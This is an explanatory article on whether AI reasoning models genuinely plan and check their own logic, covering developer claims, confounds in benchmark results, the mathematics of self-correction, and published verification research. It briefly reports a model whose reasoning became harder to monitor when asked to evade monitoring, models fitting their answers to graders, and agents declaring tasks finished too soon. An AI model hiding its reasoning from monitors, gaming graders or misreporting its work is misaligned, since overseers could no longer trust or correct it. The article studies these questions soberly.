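# Do AI models that plan and check their own logic reason better? The evidence and how developers test the claim

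## What developers claim, and what else could explain it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. If you ask an ordinary language model for the number of weekdays between two dates, it gives a number straight away. A reasoning model first works through the problem in writing, where it counts whole weeks, subtracts the weekends and perhaps tries the count a second way. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the other large developers followed. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as "a thinking model", and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* has the label "hybrid reasoning model", meaning it can reason first or answer at once.

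Developers often say that a new model plans its work and checks its own logic. Whether this is true matters for long tasks, because a model that detects its own mistakes needs less supervision than one that only makes fewer mistakes on a test.

The developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Further training on examples and human ratings makes it follow instructions. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a maths problem or programming task, an automatic checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. In the basic version of this method, nobody grades the intermediate steps. If attempts that recheck the arithmetic succeed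 more often, rechecking becomes more common, but so does anything else that tends to appear in successful attempts, whether or not it contributed to the success.

After training, an effort setting controls how much reasoning text the model may write for a task. Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.8 that the model will "think more frequently and more deeply" at higher settings; at lower ones it answers faster and uses less of a customer's allowance. Opus 4.8 starts at "high", with "extra" and "max" above that. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) lists four "thinking levels" for one of Google's newest models. A single model therefore has several scores on any test, one for each setting, and the settings aren't equivalent across models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the model thinks more at the higher levels than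 Opus 4.6 did, particularly late in long jobs.

### The wording, and who stands behind it

OpenAI's announcement of o1 set the pattern for later claims by developers. The company wrote that training had taught the model to refine its strategies, recognise and correct its mistakes, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

Anthropic has stayed closest to that language. In April 2026 it wrote that Opus 4.7 "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back". Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the new model as "much stronger at verifying its work and iterating carefully until it succeeds" (Fortune (2026) covered that release on 24 July). The company announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the model "questions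 and verifies its own work", and that on long runs it builds controls and flags results that don't reproduce.

OpenAI and Google now emphasize results more. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with test scores and praises the model's judgment. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens". Google's one-line descriptions are vaguer. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, credited that model on 28 October with "long horizon capabilities", meaning it can keep working on a job over many steps, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered "frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis" on 18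 November. Neither phrase mentions checking, but a buyer will probably assume the models do it, because a job of several hundred steps tends to fail if errors go uncaught.

The kind of checking that developers describe has also changed since 2024. OpenAI's sentence about o1 was about mistakes in reasoning, while the 2026 examples are mostly about using tools to test finished work. One Opus 5 customer reported that the model opened its web pages in a browser at desktop and phone widths, found a checkout button that was off the screen, and fixed it. OpenAI describes Astra building a website and then testing that every function on it works. This is useful, but the model gets its evidence from the browser. Finding a gap in an argument by rereading it is a different skill, though "verify" can refer to either.

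The closest claim to "plans its work and checks its own logic" comes from a customer testimonial for Opus 5. A tester who looks forward to using the model in JetBrains' programming tools wrote that it "catches its own logical faults during planning rather than after the fact", but the remark comes with no measurement. Anthropic made a milder claim about verification and supported it with examples. In one, at a trading firm, the model had no live data feed to validate its code against and built its own test for the code.

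Anthropic separated tester reports from its own measurements more clearly for Opus 4.8. Early testers reported that the model flags uncertainty more often and makes fewer unsupported claims. Anthropic's own evaluation found it around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. That evaluation measured one kind of check on one kind of work, and it isn't evidence about planning.

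Testimonials are somewhat suspect as evidence, because the company picks which ones to print and the people who write them seldom describe a controlled comparison. When they do give numbers, the tests are usually private. One customer reported 9 percentage points more accuracy on financial modelling, with a third fewer turns and tool calls, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Independent impressions can be less favourable. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers of those models ran into unproductive loops and tasks declared finished too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. Planning and checking ought to prevent both failures. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Neither the customers nor the reviewers are a representative sample, so their reports can at most suggest what to measure.

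### Four claims inside one sentence

The claim that a model plans its work and checks its own logic can mean at least four things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

1. The model writes plans and checks.
2. Those plans and checks change its answers for the better.
3. The benefit carries over to new kinds of problem.
4. A process inside the network does what the text describes.

A reader can tell whether a model writes plans and checks by counting them in its written reasoning. To find out whether they help, a tester has to compare answers with and without them, because a check that always ends in "yes, that's correct" only makes the reasoning longer. Testing whether the habits transfer requires problems unlike the ones in training. A model might learn to substitute its solution back into an equation because this was often rewarded in training, but have no comparable habit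 when it reads a contract.

The claim about the inside of the network is the most demanding, but it doesn't entail all the others. A network could in principle run a faithful check that works only for arithmetic. The claim is hard to establish because a model's written reasoning may not match its computation. A model can reach its answer early and then write a derivation that played no part in it, or it can do the work without writing it down. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The company attributed this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and partly to its ability to solve problems "with fewer written steps". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fast Company Middle East that it is natural for models to give less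 information about their work in plain language as they grow more capable, and that the company needs new methods to make them more "verbose".

There may also be an architectural reason. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* attributes "recurrent depth reasoning" to the model. In research papers, the term means running the same layers of a network several times before producing the next word, so the model does more of the work without producing text anyone can read. OpenAI's announcement doesn't use the term, so TechRadar's report is weak support for this explanation. Even without that report, the presence or absence of written checks in an answer doesn't prove whether the model checked its logic.

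### Six other explanations

Better planning and checking would explain why a new model scores higher and gives answers that look more careful, but so would any of the following, alone or in combination.

| Explanation | How it works | What would tell it apart from better planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test questions or their answers sit in the training data, and the model recalls them | The gain shrinks on equally hard problems written after training ended |
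| More computation | The model spends more on each question | The old model catches up when it may spend the same amount (an equal-compute baseline) |
| A better harness | The software around the model (tools, prompts, retries, limits) does more of the work | The old model gains as much inside the new harness |
| More knowledge | The model knows more facts and methods, so its first attempt is right more often | The gain disappears when the question supplies the facts and methods it needs |
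| A careful-sounding style | The model has picked up phrases like "let me verify", which do nothing | Answers stay the same when a tester deletes the checks |
| Learning what graders reward | The model fits its answers to the marking rule | The gain disappears under a marking method that the model never met in training |

OpenAI itself raised the possibility that contamination had inflated scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, but both models' training data might have included those old vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

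Contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not permit the attack at all under the test's rules, so 100% may be out of reach. The new set may also be harder in other ways. Sol scored 5.5% when the test cut every run off at 300 turns, but reached 11.5% with fewer limits. The scores therefore mix the effects of contamination, difficulty and a harness setting. Astra still leads on the fresh set, and recall can't easily explain that. It is unclear whether the lead comes from planning, from checking or from knowing more about browsers.

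The harness matters even more for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the model explores unfamiliar environments and works out how to solve them. OpenAI lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in an OpenAI harness that changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", and the changes don't specifically target this benchmark. The footnote doesn't mention Sol. Without a score for Sol in the same harness, readers can't tell how much of the 92-point gap comes from the model and how much from the harness.

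Careful behaviour can also come from the harness. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI instructed Astra to read the project's guidelines and inspect nearby code, tests and documentation. OpenAI says it did not optimise this prompt for the test. Still, a model following such an instruction will resemble one that plans unprompted. Anthropic sells something similar in the "dynamic workflows" feature released with Opus 4.8. The model plans a job, runs hundreds of copies of itself in parallel and verifies the output before reporting back. In Anthropic's own example, the output is checked against the customer's existing test suite. When such a job succeeds, the workflow and the people who wrote the tests deserve some of the credit.

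Checking uses extra tokens, so its effect is hard to separate from that of more computation. Extra computation is partly how checking works, and it is a rival explanation only if the same amount would have produced the same gain through a simpler method, such as answering five times and keeping the most common answer. Published scores rarely allow that comparison. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 uses the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise, and its FrontierCode 2.0 row compares Fable 5.2 on "xhigh" effort (49.1%) with Gemini 4 Carbon on medium (41.1%).

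Some evidence counts against the idea that newer models simply write more. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 models use fewer output tokens, and one customer found that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on a trading benchmark with roughly a seventh of the reasoning tokens. But fewer tokens don't necessarily mean less computation, because a larger network does more computation for each token, as would one that loops through its layers.

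Knowledge is probably the hardest of the six to separate. A tester can easily add the missing facts to a question, but knowing which method suits a problem is also knowledge. A model that recalls the right method at the first attempt looks much like one that planned.

### From 70% to 78%: an invented example

Take a developer who tests an old and a new model on the same 1,000 questions. The old model gets 700 right and the new one 780. The old model gave bare answers; nine in ten of the new model's answers contain a line such as "let me check this by substituting back". Chance is an unlikely explanation, since with 1,000 questions the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points. (With 100 questions it would be about 6, and chance would belong on the list too.)

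Seeing what the checks contributed requires knowing the candidate answer, which is the answer the model had before it checked. The three histories below all end at 780.

| What the checks did | Right before the check | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired errors | 700 | 95 | 15 | 780 |
| Confirmed everything | 780 | 0 | 0 | 780 |
| Did more harm than good | 800 | 20 | 40 | 780 |

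In its announcement, the developer reports the last column and correctly says that the answers now contain checks. The announcement is consistent with all three rows, including the bottom one, where the model would do better with the checks switched off.

In the middle row, the whole gain arose before any checking began, so the lines about substituting back didn't contribute to it. The totals can't show where the gain came from. Perhaps 300 of the questions had leaked into the training data, and the old model got 210 of those right and the new one 290, while both got 490 of the other 700, for totals of 700 and 780. Or perhaps nothing leaked, and the new model knows more chemistry. Or the developer may have trained it against the same style of automatic marker that the test uses, and it learned to put its answers in the form that the marker accepts.

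The checks clearly had an effect in the top row, but the old model might do as well with the same number of tokens. If it also reaches 780 when it can use that many tokens on repeated attempts, then checking is one of several ways to turn computation into correct answers, and the new model has no special advantage in doing so. If the old model stays at 700 however many tokens it uses, the case for better checking is much stronger, though only for these questions.

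So besides the two scores, the developer would have to report the candidate answers, the result with the checks deleted, the result on fresh questions of matched difficulty, and the old model's result on an equal budget in the same harness. None of this is unusual, but it takes much more work than running a benchmark twice.

### Which "genuine" anyone can test

Arguments about these models are often about whether the reasoning is "genuine", a word that covers several kinds of question. Some are empirical. One is whether the reasoning is reliable, meaning how often the steps and the answer are right, and whether they stay right when the model tries again or someone rewords the question. Another is whether it transfers to problems unlike those in training. A third is whether it is causally effective, so that removing a check or planting an error in a plan changes the answer as expected if the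 model were using it. Each can be measured, and the results could count against the developer's claim. A model may also do well on one measure and poorly on another.

Two people can agree on all of those numbers and still disagree about whether the model "really" reasons, because one reserves the word for beings that understand what they are saying and the other uses it for any process that dependably gets from premises to conclusions. They make the same predictions about what the model can do, so on that subject they disagree only about a word, and another benchmark won't settle it. Their disagreement may still involve a serious question about minds.

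## When planning and checking can improve an answer

In the invented example, a model could end with 780 right answers whether its checks repaired errors or did more harm than good. Five rates determine which happens.

Let p be the share of questions the model gets right on its first attempt. It then checks every answer and flags a share h of the wrong ones (the hit rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). It reworks the flagged answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Reworking corrects a wrong answer with probability r and makes a right answer wrong with probability d.

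Of the answers that started out right, the model keeps p(1 − fd), because it flags a share f of them and spoils a share d of those. To this it adds (1 − p)hr from the wrong answers that it flags and repairs:

accuracy after one check = p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)hr

Checking helps only if (1 − p)hr is larger than pfd. The table applies this condition with h = 0.5, r = 0.4 and d = 0.5.

| First-answer accuracy (p) | False-alarm rate (f) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after the check |
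|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.595 | 0.060 | 0.655 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9025 | 0.010 | 0.9125 |

In the top row, checking raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. When the false-alarm rate triples, accuracy falls by 4.5 points instead, even though the model repairs as many errors as before. The check in the bottom row is as good as the one in the top row, but the model starts at 95% accuracy, so it has few errors to repair and many correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

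*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. The repair rate hr must exceed the spoiling rate fd multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the model's starting accuracy. The multiplier is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. With fd at 0.05, as in the top and bottom rows, the 95% model would have to repair 95% of its errors to keep its accuracy from falling. So checking can help an older model but hurt its more accurate successor on the same test. It can also help a single model on hard questions but hurt it on easy ones.

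More rounds don't remove the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the rates stay constant, accuracy converges to hr/(hr + fd) from any starting point. With the values in the top row, the limit is 0.8. A model that starts at 0.7 rises to about 0.776 after five rounds, while one that starts at 0.95 falls towards 0.8. The predicted curves closely matched five rounds of real self-correction, though the models tested are now old.

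For comparison with the invented values, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured a hit rate of 61% and a repair rate of 49% in models that work at a command line. Automatic marking can distort such rates. If a marker can't read an answer, it counts the answer as wrong, so a second pass that only tidies the format looks like a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated format changes from real corrections and found that format explained essentially all of the change in its self-correction results.

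### The same computation, spent on a vote

Instead of checking, the model could answer three times and keep the majority answer. If each attempt has an independent 0.7 chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, which is higher than the 0.725 with checking.

The vote uses more compute than one round of checking, but not enough to explain its higher accuracy. Suppose a check takes as much compute as an answer. The model reworks 22% of its answers (half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones), so one round takes the compute of 2.22 answers in total. A second round raises the total to about 3.4 answers and the accuracy to 0.744, still below the accuracy of a three-answer vote. A five-answer vote reaches 0.837, more than this kind of checking would reach in any number of rounds.

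A test of checking needs a baseline that uses about the same amount of computation. A developer who compares two rounds of checking with a single answer would accurately report a gain of 4.4 points, but a customer could have gained 8.4 points with the old model by taking a vote among three answers, which uses slightly less computation.

Voting is not always better than checking. At p = 0.4, if the wrong answers all agree, a vote of three lowers accuracy to 0.352, while the check from the top row raises it to 0.5. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, whereas two correct proofs rarely match line by line.

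The model's response to a flag matters as much as the flag itself. In the first table, it corrects 40% of the wrong answers it reworks. If it instead started afresh, and the new attempt were as good as any other, r would be 0.7 and d would be 0.3. Accuracy would then be 0.784, the same as the vote, with 2.22 answers instead of 3. The terms in p would also cancel, so checking would improve accuracy whenever h > f, meaning that the check flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

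Models often fail to start afresh when an earlier attempt is still in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a wrong draft, told them to verify it and had them solve the problem again. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% without a draft to 17.5% with one. GPT-5's barely changed (88.8% to 88.1%), though it fell about 6 points on another set. The new solutions tended to resemble the draft in structure, and labeling the draft as wrong didn't prevent this. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy declined, while majority voting steadily raised it.

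There is also some evidence for revision. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), an explicit critique before each revision improved results in most settings. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500, or 12 more problems out of 500. But that comparison is between revising with and without a critique, so it provides little evidence about whether either is a better use of tokens than voting.

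### Errors that repeat

All of this assumed that a second attempt has the same chance of success whether the first succeeded or failed, which is rarely true. Imagine a model that always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets another 20% wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. Its accuracy is still 0.7, but a majority vote of three attempts also gives 0.7, because voting doesn't help on questions where the model has an even chance or is always wrong. Checking with fresh retries gives 0.72. Most of the gain from either method has disappeared, and a tester couldn't have predicted this from the overall accuracy alone.

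*Odds Law* (2026) shows that, in general, as the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate falls only to the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Extra votes also add little when voters' errors are correlated. If the errors of n voters have correlation γ, those voters are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

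Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that a model had given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

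The same problem reduces the share of errors that a check catches. If a model's answer rests on a false assumption, its check of that answer probably rests on the same assumption. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions and adjusted for how lenient each was in general. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the same pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from another family checked them. An extra self-check may also add little because some models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', against 1–2% for two older families. A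 small gain from an extra check therefore doesn't prove that the built-in checks are useless.

### Checking every step

On a long problem, an early mistake can make every later step wrong. If each step has a 0.95 probability of being right and the answer needs 20 right steps, the model succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Checking each step can therefore help much more than checking only the final answer.

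In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version of this case, in which the model proposes a step, checks it, and either accepts it or tries again from the same point. They proved that with unlimited retries, checking raises accuracy exactly when the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, the same condition as for fresh retries above. The checker only has to be better than guessing. With h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, accepted steps are right 97.2% of the time instead of 95%, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 56%. To get there, the model has to propose about 23 steps instead of 20. False alarms increase that number because the model has to redo correct steps. When the number of steps is limited, false alarms can do more harm than missed errors.

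The team then trained very small transformers, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all language models. The models first learned to imitate worked solutions. Some also learned from a rule-based checker's labels to mark their own steps right or wrong. The table shows the multiplication accuracy of models that gave each step a single label, on problems where the longer number has six to eight digits.

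| Model size | Never learned to check | Learned to check, checks off | Learned to check, checks on | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 37.6% |
| 4 million | 37.3% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 23.6% |
| 16 million | 65.9% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 13.9% |

All three models missed fewer than 4% of wrong steps, so according to the theorem each should have improved with checking, but the smallest scored 8.1 points lower. The theorem allows unlimited retries and assumes that each is as good as the last. The test had a step limit, and a rejected attempt is often a sign that the model can't handle that step. Yu and colleagues show in an appendix that the limit on false alarms becomes stricter when retries get worse in this way. In another experiment, they set the checks' error rates and let the 4-million-parameter model learn whether to check through reinforcement learning.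 It ended up checking about 60% of its steps when the false alarm rate was 10%, and stopped checking altogether when the rate was 40%.

More surprisingly, the smallest model improved from 2.0% to 52.7% even with the checks off. Learning to recognise wrong steps had made it much better at producing correct ones. The team suggests that the extra task forces the network to form more useful internal representations of the problem. Additional training on the worked solutions is an unlikely explanation, because a 1-million model trained on the same solutions again with a more detailed labelling scheme reached only 2.2%. The 16-million row shows that the effect isn't universal, and no model got above 10% on numbers of nine or ten digits, which were longer than any in training.

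Training on checks may improve a model even when it doesn't visibly check its answers. If so, a test that switches the checks off would miss part of their benefit. It is unknown whether this effect exists in models as large as commercial ones.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A model can only benefit from its own checks if it can recognise some mistakes that it couldn't avoid making. This is plausible for some problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take a long search, but you can confirm a completed one by checking that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Likewise, someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order won't find one until the 24th prime, 89, but can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication.

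A trained model can also learn to check answers to a problem without being able to solve it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to judge accurately whether a proposed route through a network of points visited each point once and returned to the start, but they could not produce such a route.

Checking is much less useful for multiplication. A wrong product breaks no visible rule, so the sure way to check it is to calculate it again, with the same chances of error. Recalling a fact is similar. If a model has the wrong year for a treaty, it can check the year only against the memory that produced it, unless it can look the treaty up or knows other dates that conflict. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Qwen2 models were no better at checking factual answers than at giving them. However, it disputes that this result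 applies broadly and attributes it to facts that appeared often in the training data. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, which fits this pattern.

It is sometimes easy to show that an answer is wrong but hard to show that it is right. For example, a single failing input proves that a program is faulty, but a hundred successful runs don't prove that it is correct. A model can therefore be reliable when it reports an error but unreliable when it reports that there are none.

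How much a model gains from checking its own answers depends on the model as well as the problem. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers under nearly every method, even where they answered a fair share of questions correctly. Medium and large models did gain, but only if they reasoned step by step before judging an answer.

### What the written steps add

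Written reasoning also changes what a transformer can compute, whatever the steps contain. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the question is. Suppose someone describes a thousand swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. The natural method is to update the arrangement after every swap, but the model has too few layers to make all those updates in sequence before answering. A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap can read it back and continue from there.

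In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much intermediate reasoning steps add to what a transformer can compute for an input of length n.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
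| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass over the input, including the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer and show only what some setting of the network's weights could do. Training may never find that setting, and a polynomial number of steps can be far too many to run. The limits also apply only to standard transformers. A network that loops through its layers would be able to do some of the extra sequential work without writing out any steps.

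In theory, then, a model may need to write to solve some problems, but a given improvement may not come from what the words say. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. They trained a 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero (each item is a short string of digits, added without carrying). The model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but without them it failed on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. On a related task with pairs, it reached 94% with dots.

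Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, even though the dot itself has no content. The network can add one pair of items at one dot and another pair at the next, and a later layer can look for a third item that completes the sum. These calculations happen in parallel, so dots can't replace a long sequence in which each result depends on the last. Formally, a transformer with dots stays inside TC⁰. The models were also hard to train. They learned to use the dots only from demonstrations that split the problem into parallel parts, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not improve with filler.

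Newer models can answer better when filler text separates the question from the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Neither model had special training to use filler. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Gains on other tasks were smaller, and a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

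Deleting a model's written checks removes both the words and the positions at which the network could calculate, so a lower score doesn't prove that the content of the checks helped. A better control replaces each check with filler of the same length. If deleting the checks lowers the score but replacing them with filler doesn't, the model needed the extra positions for calculation rather than the words.

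### What a plan can save

A plan made before the work starts can help in ways that later checks can't, most obviously by narrowing the search. A task with ten decisions and three options at each has 59,049 possible routes, and a plan that correctly settles five of those decisions leaves 243.

A plan can also reduce the number of steps in a solution. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, a 20-step solution succeeds 36% of the time and a 10-step solution 60%. But the plan itself may be wrong. If a bad plan always leads to a wrong answer, following a 10-step plan is better than working through 20 steps without one only when the plan is sound more than about 60% of the time.

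A model can waste many steps on a dead end because each step may look fine when the model takes it. Yu and colleagues tested a method that returns to an earlier point after several rejected attempts. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a 4-million-parameter model with detailed labels scored 5.2% without checks, 16.9% when it could only retry the current step, and 45.7% when it could also go back. In multiplication, the model did worse when it could go back (42.4%) than when it could only retry (47.6%). A wrong Sudoku grid eventually breaks a rule that the model can see, but a wrong partial product shows no such sign of error. Good planning would avoid some of this backtracking, and probably saves the most work where mistakes stay hidden longest.

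Finally, a plan can keep steps consistent with one another. Suppose a model writes a booking system in which one part stores dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first. The system would then read 4 May as 5 April. A plan that sets the date format at the start prevents this error, which a step-by-step checker could easily miss because neither part is wrong on its own.

The same influence over later steps makes a bad plan harmful. Every step that relies on it inherits the mistake, so the errors are no longer independent, and checking the steps against the plan won't reveal them. Checking the plan itself takes little work at the start, when a correction means rewriting a few lines. After twenty steps, a correction may mean redoing all of them with the abandoned work still in the context. Cheng and colleagues found models in this situation repeating the structure of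 a draft that they knew to be wrong.

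## Benchmark scores in announcements, and outside retests

Developers publish tables of benchmark scores but seldom publish hit rates or false-alarm rates. Each score depends on choices about how to run the test, and some of those choices can change a score about as much as switching to a new model does.

### How a developer makes the table

A system card is the report of test results that a developer publishes with a model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, each score is by default the average of five trials at maximum effort, with many exceptions. Anthropic ran the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond 25 times, and it ran the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort instead of maximum. On ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program scored below 90% on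 the hidden tests. The rivals' scores in the summary table come from their own system cards or from public leaderboards, so other people chose how those tests were run.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% in a harness called Terminus-2, against 66.1% for Opus 4.7. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 82.7% on the same test, using updated figures from Anthropic's next system card and noting harness changes. The new set-up apparently added 8.1 points to an unchanged model, nearly as much as the 8.5 points between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's listed score also rose, from 78.2% to 83.4%, with the later figure coming from OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Server speed affects scores too, because the tasks have fixed time limits and a model running on slower machines gets less done.

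Tools raised Opus 4.8's score from 49.8% to 57.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Scores also depend on the grader when a program can't mark the answers. On DRACO, a test of research reports, the benchmark's creators found that changing the grading model could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking stayed the same. But when Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, moved some of its checks to a newer grading model, most models' overall scores changed by less than a point.

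Anthropic's current Opus page gives standard errors for some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has only 66 tasks, they are 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and 1.6 to 2 points for the other Claude models. OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8% on that test, without error bars. If Astra's score is about as noisy as the Claude scores, the 2.1-point gap is smaller than one standard error of the difference, and chance could easily have produced it.

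Anthropic also discloses in the Opus page's footnotes that older models did some of the work behind Opus 5.5's scores. When Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it, and Opus 5 took over blocked biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered the scores. Zapier ran its own AutomationBench test on Opus 5.5 without any fallback and counted blocked tasks as failures.

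OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, which adds a small upward bias because the maximum of several noisy scores includes some luck. If a model is equally good at six settings and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 comparison also uses each model's best setting, "xhigh" for Opus 5.5 and "high" for Astra.

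### Comparisons that bear on planning and checking

Running the same model with its reasoning on and off shows what the reasoning contributes, which a best score alone doesn't. OpenAI's announcement of Astra doesn't include this comparison, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, ran the model at every effort setting, including "none". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

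| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapter, where the scores were already close to 100%. Even at "none", Astra can still write notes between moves, and ARC Prize found that these notes could hold rules, coordinates and ordered lists of moves to make. A model that plans in its notes loses less when the tester turns down its reasoning. More reasoning effort also didn't always raise the score, since "low" did far worse than "none".

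In the standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost about half as much as "none" and scored much higher, so spending on reasoning worked better than spending on more moves. One would expect this if planning prevents wasted moves. But a model that gets stuck also adds to the cost, so part of the saving may be a result of winning.

These figures also suggest that OpenAI's context features account for about 37 points of the 92-point gap between Astra and Sol, and that about 55 points remain when both models use the same harness. This assumes that Sol's 7.8% comes from the standard harness, which it probably does, because ARC Prize has only now begun to report both harnesses as a matter of policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in attributing the result to the software.

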